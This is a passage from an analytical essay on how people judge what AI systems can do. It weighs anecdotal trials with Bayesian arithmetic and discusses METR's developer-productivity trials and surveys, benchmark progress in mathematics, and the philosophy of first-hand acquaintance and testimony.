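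People therefore learn most from a trial about the task they tried, something about closely similar tasks, and very little about AI in general. A model that has solved an open problem in number theory may still make mistakes when booking a train, so enthusiasts should be as careful about generalizing from a success as critics should be about generalizing from a failure.

### A worked example

Made-up figures can illustrate the difference between successes and failures. Suppose a person starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that a system can do a certain task. If the system can do it, a casual try succeeds with probability 0.4, since casual users often choose poor prompts or settings. If it can't, a try still appears to succeed with probability 0.02, through luck or an error in checking.

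The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a success it is 0.4/0.02, or 20, and for a failure it is 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61. By Bayes' rule, the person multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 1, by this ratio. One checked success gives odds of 20 to 1, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.95. One failure gives odds of 0.61 to 1, which lowers the probability only to 0.38.

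If failures are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 0.61, and five reduce the probability to 0.08. But five tries with one prompt are not independent. A capable system might succeed 40% of the time because four prompts in ten nearly always work and the other six almost never do. A prompt that has failed once is probably the kind that almost never works, and it will keep failing whether or not the system has the ability. The later failures therefore add little evidence, and the probability stays close to 0.38. To learn more, the person has to change something that might have caused the failure, such as the wording, the tools or the information supplied. Aaronson did this when he explained to GPT-5 what was wrong with its answer.

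A failure is also stronger evidence when the tester is skilled. If a careful tester can get a capable system to succeed nine times out of ten, then a single failure by that tester brings the probability that the system is capable down to 0.09, almost as far as five independent failures by casual testers. This is a good reason to give more weight to experienced users when they say that a model can't do something, but not to favor their claim that it can over a beginner's checked success.

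How much a success shows depends on how well the user can check the answer, though. Suppose the user mistakes a fifth of failed answers for good ones. An apparent success then has a probability of 0.52 if the system is capable and about 0.22 if it isn't, so it raises the user's confidence that the system is capable only to 0.71.

### Failures that nobody points out

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to measure how often users let failures pass. They randomly sampled about 27,000 English conversations from the WildChat collection, roughly 1,000 a month from May 2023 to July 2025. WildChat's anonymous users had received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high, and also rated the task's complexity. Three other models looked for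 signs of trouble, and one of them then decided whether the conversation contained a failure and, if so, whether it was visible (the user gave some sign of it), invisible or mixed.

Potts and Sudhof analyzed 20,969 conversations after excluding two large, unusual batches, one mostly from a viral recipe for writing image prompts and the other apparently from someone's automated chat group. Of the conversations with highly fluent users, 64% contained a failure, compared with 24% for users with minimal fluency. The highly fluent users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. They also argued with the system and refined their requests in 93% of conversations, while the least fluent did so in under 1%. Failures were visible 59% of the time for the highly fluent users and 12% of the time for the least fluent.

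Heavy users often blame a critic's disappointing results on how the critic used the system. These figures make that a poor guess when the only evidence is that the critic reports many failures, since the most skillful users ran into the most failures. This doesn't mean skill is useless, because when Potts and Sudhof statistically controlled for conversation length and task complexity, greater fluency was associated with a higher success rate.

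The result about visibility is weaker than it looks. The rating model judged fluency from the same conversations that the other models searched for failures, and it counted pushing back and refining as signs of fluency. Pushing back also makes failures visible, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent. The gap also narrows if we count conversations instead of failures. The user let a failure, or part of one, pass in about 21% of the least fluent users' conversations and 26% of the most fluent users', whose tasks were harder.

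Invisible failures can also leave users with opposite impressions of AI. Some users accept a wrong answer and leave satisfied. Others see that the answer is useless and close the window without complaining, a pattern that Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway and found to be typical of the least fluent group. The users who were fooled will overrate AI, and some of those who walked away will become the critics whom heavy users complain about. No one can tell from transcripts alone how many users are in each group. The sample is also old, with GPT-4.1 mini as its newest model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

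### "That was an old version"

Heavy users' standard reply to a critic who reports a failure is that the critic tried the wrong model. Mollick was already saying this in 2023, when his audiences knew only the free version of ChatGPT. He blamed OpenAI's decision to give away its weaker model for the split between the majority who were unimpressed by AI and the minority who thought it was a huge deal. Ptacek made the same argument to programmers in June 2025, treating trials more than six months old as out of date.

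In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy argued that two groups were talking past each other about AI capabilities, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group had tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and remembered the silly mistakes. The other used the newest models in harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, and had watched them reorganize whole codebases unaided.

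Karpathy's explanation has two parts, the tier people use and the field they use it in. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can reward a program for passing its tests, but nobody has an equally clear test for a good essay. In the passage Willison quoted, Karpathy added that business customers pay more for technical work, so companies put most of their people on improving it.

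The two parts call for different responses. A programmer who has used only the free tier should try a better model, but a novelist who tries one may notice little improvement, and may be right that there isn't much to notice. Telling both of them to upgrade assumes that tier is the only thing that matters. Tier does still matter, since *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, promised the new model to developers and to subscribers on four paid plans, and did not mention free users.

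The best-known recent version is *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, an essay by the AI researcher Christian Szegedy dated October 3, 2026, which compares AI in mathematics to early aviation. In his analogy, mathematicians are explorers on foot in a jungle, and some of them laughed because the first airplanes crashed at its edge. Szegedy writes that skeptics who say AI can't conjecture, theorize or explain are "describing last spring's models".

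The worked example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose that new models don't lose abilities, and that if the old model couldn't do the task, there is a 0.3 chance that a newer one can. If p is the probability that the old model could do the task, the probability that the new one can is p + 0.3(1 − p).

| What the person saw with the old model | Probability that the old model can do the task | Probability that the newer model can |
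|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One failure | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Five independent failures | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| One checked success | 0.95 | 0.97 |

After one casual failure with the old model, the person should think it more likely than not that the new one can do the task. Even five independent failures leave the chance above one in three. The old failures still matter, since someone who had seen no trials would put the chance at 0.65. Old successes, unlike old failures, remain almost as informative about a new model, so enthusiasts can discount a critic's old failures and keep their own old successes without hypocrisy. This assumes that models keep their abilities, which is only roughly true. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o on several sets of the difficult sentences described earlier.

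### How fast failures go out of date

The figure of 0.3 was an assumption, and the strength of the reply depends on the real figure for the task in dispute. FrontierMath Tier 4 gives some idea of that figure for mathematics. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, traces the scores. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

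The early and late scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI repaired the benchmark in between. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. But the repairs can't explain the rise. Even if the best model of July 2025 had deserved full credit on all 19 faulty problems, it would have scored only about 43%. Someone who tested a frontier model on research-level problems in the summer of 2025 and still cited the result in the autumn of 2026 was badly out of date.

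Results on open problems are very different. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving them $300 per problem and requiring proofs that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems, and the other four systems solved none.

These results can replace the assumed 0.3. Claude Fable 5 left 9.8% of Tier 4 unsolved and Astra left 2.4%, so moving from one to the other cut the unsolved share by about three quarters. On the Erdős problems, Astra solved only 3% of those the other models had failed to solve. In the worked example, the first rate would raise the probability after five failures from 0.08 to 0.77, and the second would raise it only to 0.11. "You tried an old model" is therefore a strong reply about some tasks and a weak one about others, even within mathematics and with the same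 new model.

Aaronson's experience gives some idea of how the change looks to one person doing their own work, which benchmarks can't show. He had tried similar problems with the then-new reasoning models about a year before his success of September 2025, and his results were not "nearly as good". This comparison is better than most anecdotes because the same expert judged both models in his own field. It is still loose, because the problems were not identical, he may have become better at prompting in the meantime, and he doesn't say how often he tried. Hopkins, who commented on the post, had tried similar exchanges with chatbots, but they usually produced arguments with hidden mistakes that took a long time to find.

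Aaronson also said in September 2025 that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, at least not a correct and good one. Thirteen months later, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discussed OpenAI's 372 proofs. Aaronson had no doubt that once mathematicians understood the new ideas in them, they would be able to do all sorts of new things. Leech and colleagues considered it normal for research at the frontier that OpenAI had by then withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), by two members of MIT's mathematics department, dates the ability of frontier models to do mathematical research to 2026. If that date is right, Aaronson's remark was correct when he made it.

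### The objection that the reply never ends

Days after Ptacek's essay appeared, the software consultant Ludicity published an angry reply, *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*. Ludicity accepted that skepticism might have been correct six months earlier and become wrong since, because progress was so fast, but asked, "But then why did people sound exactly the same six months ago?" Enthusiasts had been just as excited then about pasting code out of ChatGPT, which Ptacek now dismissed as not the real thing. If they say at every release that earlier failures no longer matter, no failure can count as evidence against their claims.

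People who praised the AI tools of 2023 in the same words they now use for agents were probably wrong about the 2023 tools, so a listener should trust their enthusiasm less. They may still be right about agents, and the way to find out is to test the agents directly.

If the reply to a critic is only that their experience is out of date, it is fair to object that nobody could refute it, because the same can be said after any trial of any model once the next one comes out. Szegedy does something similar in his essay. He says that the skeptics are describing last spring's models, and then that their description will no longer hold "within months". If it described only last spring's models, it would already be false. In October, a critic can check whether current models conjecture and explain, but nobody can yet check what models will do by the following spring. A critic who describes today's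 models correctly has made no mistake, even if Szegedy's forecast comes true.

The reply becomes fair when it names a task, a model and a date. A critic who reads "The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026" can see exactly what has changed, and anyone who doubts it can look for an error. The reply should also describe the conditions of the trial. Adamczewski and Bloom, following a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, note that announcements of mathematical successes often omit the failures, the number of attempts and their cost, the amount of human guidance, and whether a solution was already in the literature. The number of attempts matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the system, though it hardly matters to the question of whether the system can do the task. OpenAI gave the number of problems it had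 tried in October, but it published its prompts for only ten of the 372.

Ptacek's version met part of this standard. He named a field (software) and a method (agents), and he wrote at a definite time, but he named no task on which a doubter could compare the old way with the new. Ludicity asked for such a demonstration and eventually found a recent one through readers. Ludicity thought it was fine, "Cool, even", but it showed nowhere near the productivity gains that Ptacek's essay had led Ludicity to expect. By then the two disagreed mostly about how much time the tools save, which timed experiments such as METR's can settle but another demonstration can't.

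Critics should give the same details. Aaronson named the task and the month in his remark about research papers, and he was writing about GPT-5, so a reader in late 2026 can see what he got right and when the remark stopped being true. A critic who keeps the prompts from a failed trial can rerun them on each new model in a few minutes, and so can anyone who wants to say that the failure is out of date. Some failures will recur in newer models. A critic who said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve very few open Erdős problems for $300 each was describing the newest model available, so anyone who replied "wait for the next one" would have been making a prediction rather than correcting the critic.

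## How first-hand use misleads people

People learn from using an AI system only if they read the results correctly, and Bjarnason thinks they usually can't. He traces this view to his teens, when a good salesman sold him a bad CD player even though Bjarnason knew electronics. Around that time he read *Influence*, psychologist Robert Cialdini's book about how salespeople and con artists get around people's judgment. He concluded that neither intelligence nor willpower protects anyone from certain kinds of persuasion and the only defense is to stay away. He puts experimenting with chatbots in this category. If he is right, years of heavy use could make a person more confident about AI without making them better informed.

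### Bjarnason's argument

Bjarnason's main example is an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who had an AI agent build an authentication library, the code that checks who is logging in to a web service. The engineer was skeptical and expected to laugh at the results, but found that "the code actually looked pretty good". Many programmers took the engineer's account as strong evidence that AI works, but Bjarnason calls it gossip.

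The engineer had no control condition. He built the library once, with AI, so nobody knows how long he would have taken without it, or whether he would have done better by adapting a similar existing library.

Bjarnason also blames subjective validation, the tendency to accept something as correct because it has personal meaning. People who visit a psychic connect vague remarks to their own lives and come away impressed. He thinks programmers who try an agent on their own projects are in a similar position, and that clever ones are more vulnerable because they are better at explaining away whatever doesn't fit. But he gives no measurements of this effect in programmers, and the Cloudflare engineer is an imperfect example of it because he had expected the agent to fail.

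A model can also handle the same request well one day and badly the next, so a user who succeeds may just be lucky. Rare harms are easy to miss. If a tool does something disastrous in 1% of uses, a person who uses it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing a disaster (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 uses without a disaster, and the user would have to recognize one when it happened. Other problems fall on colleagues instead of the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that coding agents raised programmers' productivity but lengthened the reviews of their code.

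People who can't trust their own impressions usually ask others. The programmer Tim Bray wrote that talented programmers whose integrity he trusted kept telling him that language models helped them, and that the probability of their all lying or being fooled "seems very low". Bjarnason replies that the probability is extraordinarily high. He says that some of these programmers profit from AI, and points out that Ptacek's employer is a hosting company. Most of the others, he says, work in organizations that have committed to AI.

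Bray's reasoning would be sound if programmers made their mistakes independently. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong about whether AI helped, ten of them would all be wrong about once in ten million times. But if the same illusion affects them all, the tenth programmer's report adds almost nothing to the first's. Bjarnason's argument from peers therefore depends on whether such an illusion exists, which an experiment can test.

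Bjarnason goes much further in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*. He argues that most research on software productivity is marketing, and that the AI boom has biased universities, governments and employers so much that readers must assume the bias affects every study. He concludes that people should hold off on using generative models until the bubble bursts. That might be a sensible rule for acting in ignorance, as when a hospital considers an untested product, but it gives no reason to think that AI can't do a particular task. Rejecting every study also means rejecting the best evidence for Bjarnason's own view, a trial that came out soon after he wrote.

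### Where the homeopathy comparison holds

In Bjarnason's comparison with homeopathy, the patient's cold would have gone away by itself, so the recovery is almost no evidence that the remedy works. Suppose that 97% of patients would recover within two weeks if the remedy worked and 95% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio for a recovery is then 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

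To judge the claim "AI makes me faster," a programmer has to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. Finishing the task is little evidence that AI helped, because programmers finish most of their tasks either way.

The claim "the agent wrote a working library" is different because people can check it without a control group. The engineer knows where the code came from, and others can test whether it works, whatever the engineer felt while making it. Some did, and Bjarnason mentions that beginner-level security defects had already surfaced in the Cloudflare library. This is a good criticism, and it came from examining the code. It also shows that the engineer's own opinion of the code was not a sufficient check.

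The comparison is therefore stronger when the output is harder to check. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal dispute and finds the answer reassuring may, like the patient, have only that feeling to judge it by. A mathematician who checks each step of a proof does not depend on how the conversation felt.

Bjarnason's point about controls also applies to disappointed users. A programmer who gives up on an agent because it seemed slow hasn't timed the same task without it either.

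### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether programmers can tell how much AI speeds them up. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which the developers had contributed regularly for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

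Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Then, for nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers had already defined the tasks, so they couldn't tailor them to the result. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 tasks. The tasks took two hours on average.

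On the tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. The developers reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens, which let the researchers look for cheating and compare the reported times with the recordings.

Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts of the result. Everyone expected AI to save time.

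| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. They had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, since the correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and working with it throughout the study lowered their average estimate of the time it saved only from 24% to 20%.

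The screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers had accepted slower work because it was easier, but the evidence was unclear.

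They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown in all and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- It lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

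Several of these causes limit how far the slowdown generalizes. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in code a programmer doesn't know. The sample was also small, at sixteen people, and the confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, which heavy users could obviously object to. But those with experience of it slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The models are also now far out of date.

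The trial measured usefulness, and a system can be capable without being useful in this sense. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without help on the same projects, could often write the core of a requested change but leave out the documentation or tests the project required.

One participant described another limit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. He had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He had also held back large, open-ended tasks that were hard to package for the study, where AI might have saved more time. Someone replied that he seemed to be "searching for reasons to dismiss the study results". Holding back these tasks could reasonably explain why the trial might understate what AI did for him overall. It doesn't explain the mistaken estimates,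 because the developers' 20% estimate was for the work they had done in the study.

Better models can reverse the 19% slowdown, but programmers will probably still misjudge their speed because they won't know how long the same job would have taken by hand. Bray's trusted programmers could all have been sincere and skilled and still have been wrong about their speed, as this group was on average.

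### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from a wider range of projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

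METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand. Another developer said he avoided jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

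This probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five, or 27.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, even if the coin is fair.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more people. Tasks also became harder to time, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

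In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to roughly estimate how large the bias could be. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted saving at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which gave a rough overall saving of 20%. TFD deliberately leaned toward high figures, but if the missing tasks were ones that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, nothing in the sample resembled them and the true saving could be larger.

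The refusals are hard to interpret. They show that developers like having AI, and METR thinks AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But developers in the 2025 trial also believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time, so we can't tell from developers' belief alone whether AI saves them time. A claim of a tenfold saving is harder to dismiss, since nothing in that trial suggests that people mistake 20 hours for two.

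METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't keep a favorite task out of the experiment. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

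The script's speed can be timed, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how the day went. The pilot supports heavy users' claim that it matters which model a critic tried. It doesn't compare either model with working alone, because every group used a model.

### How much users think they gain

Surveys are a much cheaper way to learn about productivity, but they rely on the kind of judgments that the 2025 trial called into question. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

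Gains in speed and value differ because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. The time saved looks enormous, but the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth even a day. METR therefore expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value.

The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial, which was running that month, believed something similar about their speed but were slower with AI. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on their memories.

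METR examined seven people who had reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It doubted the claims of two more because their descriptions didn't fit what agents seemed able to do. A fifth did appear to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

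METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, and METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, so they may have corrected their estimates toward the truth, or they may have overcorrected. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to the tasks that suit AI best. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

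In an earlier experiment, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent, depending on the person. When several of the staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every answer was below the calculated figure. They may have underestimated their savings, but the calculated figure may also have been too high, because the model had guessed longer times than people did in most of 34 test cases.

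METR checked how much of one person's work would have been done at all without AI. Of eight sets of code changes, 3.5 would not have been made, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours the work would have taken by hand. Someone who calculates time saved from such estimates will count many hours they would never have spent.

The survey's sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came from its staff's networks. Respondents who used AI more, or had used it longer, reported larger gains. Practice may explain this, but it could equally be that people who gain more use AI more, or that people who have invested a lot in a tool think better of it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

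The same doubts apply to employees of the companies that make AI. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median employee reported that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

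Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, tried to estimate the gain from behavior instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the job has not sped up, a standard economic model puts the researcher's total output at

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times its former level,

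where M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may produce code of little value.

Kwa plausibly attributes the mistaken estimates of 2025 partly to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem for Anthropic's staff. But misjudgment can still affect his estimate, because his model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. If they write a lot of code because they overrate how much it helps them, or because it is fun, as Kwa acknowledges it may be, the estimate will be too high.

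Better evidence comes from what the company produced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the performance of released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, as well as surveys and interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even so, the gains are probably real and large, and Anthropic's employees seem to have been right that AI helped them a great deal, although their figure of four times was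 not a measurement.

### From one task to the next

A user who judges each result correctly can still be wrong about what the system will do next. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people infer where else a system will succeed from what they have seen it get right or wrong. They call this the "human generalization function". People tend to expect a language model to have the same pattern of abilities as a person, but a model's abilities are much more uneven.

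The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences, covering 79 kinds of task from two standard benchmarks. People's inferences followed consistent patterns that a program could learn to predict. The researchers then examined what would happen if people used a model only where they expected it to do well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a strong model's impressive answers can come to trust it with questions it will get wrong, while they soon stop trusting a weak model.

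This weakens the claim that first-hand use is the best guide to AI, because a user's successes can make their next prediction worse. But participants in the study had to generalize from examples they were given. Someone who has spent months using a model for their own work may have learned where it fails, at least on that sort of work. That knowledge will help them less in another field or with a new model.

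In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident, yet judged their scores less accurately.

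The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Participants also judged only how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, not what it could do in general. AI improved people's work in this study and slowed it in the METR trial, but in both studies people thought it had helped more than it did.

Potts and Sudhof counted the habit of questioning a model's answers as part of fluency in their study, and a person can know how language models work without having that habit. Heavy users who want to show that their experience makes them good judges should therefore describe how they check a model's answers, as well as how long they have used AI or how much they know about it.

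### Impressions of a mind

The oldest known illusion among chatbot users is that the program has a mind. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People now call the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to such programs the ELIZA effect.

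In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded from long conversations with the company's LaMDA model that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. Lemoine had much more first-hand experience of the system than nearly all his critics, but conversation was a poor way to settle the question, because a model trained on what people write about their feelings can produce similar words whether or not it has feelings. His transcripts were still good evidence that LaMDA could hold a long and fluent conversation, and critics who rejected his conclusion could have learned that from them.

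### Which judgments use distorts most

First-hand use misleads people least about individual results they can check. If an agent writes a program that sorts a company's invoices, the accountant can find out whether it works by comparing the totals with last month's. An accountant who wants the program to work may check carelessly, but that won't change the totals, and a colleague who distrusts AI can repeat the check.

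Judgments about time are worse, although large effects are easier to detect. A programmer could copy METR's method by listing their tasks and flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI on each. Even with 246 tasks, about 15 per developer, the METR trial's confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. With only 15 tasks of similar variety, the uncertainty would be about four times as large on a logarithmic scale, so the true effect could easily be nearly twice the measured one, or little more than half of it. One person's test therefore couldn't distinguish a 20% gain from a 20% loss, though it could confirm a tenfold gain. Without the coin flips, the programmer can only guess at the difference, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial guessed wrong by about 40 percentage points on average.

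First-hand use probably misleads people most when nothing in ordinary use corrects their mistakes. A programmer usually finds out when their code breaks, but may never learn how many hours a colleague spent reviewing it. Someone who decides that a chatbot has feelings, or that it must be good at law because it is good at programming, can believe this for years if they never test the belief. A heavy user's report that an agent wrote a particular program, when the program is available to inspect, therefore deserves more trust than their estimate of how productive AI has made them.

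## Judging capabilities without using the system

People who have never used an AI system can't be misled by using it, but they need another way to find out what it can do. The strong version of the heavy users' premise holds that there is no other way. Hardly anyone believes that learning ordinary facts requires first-hand experience, since a person can learn the boiling point of nitrogen without measuring it. But some philosophers believe something similar about beauty, and their reasons can be compared with the case of AI.

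### The acquaintance principle

In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim wrote that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on only "within very narrow limits". He called this the acquaintance principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the idea to Kant, who wrote that a hundred voices praising a poem could not make a man agree that it was beautiful if he did not find it beautiful himself.

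Supporters of the principle often start from examples. If the editor of a film magazine tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made, it would be odd for her to form a confident opinion on his word alone. It also sounds wrong to say that *Guernica* is harrowing without having seen it. Frank Sibley's work suggests a reason. A painting's beauty depends on its colors and shapes, but no law connects those features to beauty, so nobody can work out from a list of them whether the painting is beautiful. Nguyen, a more recent defender of judging for oneself, thinks that people value art mainly for the activity of judging it, and that someone who defers to a critic skips that activity, like a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line.

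Budd replies that people with a general grasp of beauty can understand the claim that a painting is beautiful without having seen it, just as they can understand that a door is green without having seen the door. Meskin points out that people readily accept other people's word about the beauty of a landscape. They also choose films because a critic praised them. Conceptual art is another supposed counterexample, although *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that a properly qualified version of the principle survives it. Tooming (2026) notes that philosophers still disagree about what the principle means. It seems most plausible as a claim about appreciation. A review can give people good reason to think a painting is worth seeing, even though it can't give them the experience of the painting.

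Capabilities lack the features that make first-hand experience seem necessary for judgment. A report can settle what a system did. If a mathematician has checked a model's proof and says that it is valid, a reader who trusts the mathematician can conclude that the model can prove that theorem. People who ask what AI can do also usually care more about getting the right answer than about working it out themselves, so they have no reason to avoid relying on other people's reports.

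Even where taste matters, the principle requires less first-hand experience than heavy users do. Someone who wants to know whether a model writes good short stories probably has to read some, but they can read stories that other people generated, just as an art critic can judge Picasso's paintings without having painted them.

### Depending on what other people know

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people hold most of their beliefs without evidence of their own, and that this is often rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but had not done the research. On his account, person B can have good reasons to believe a claim because B has good reasons to believe that person A does. B's evidence is about A's competence and honesty, and B may not understand A's reasons.

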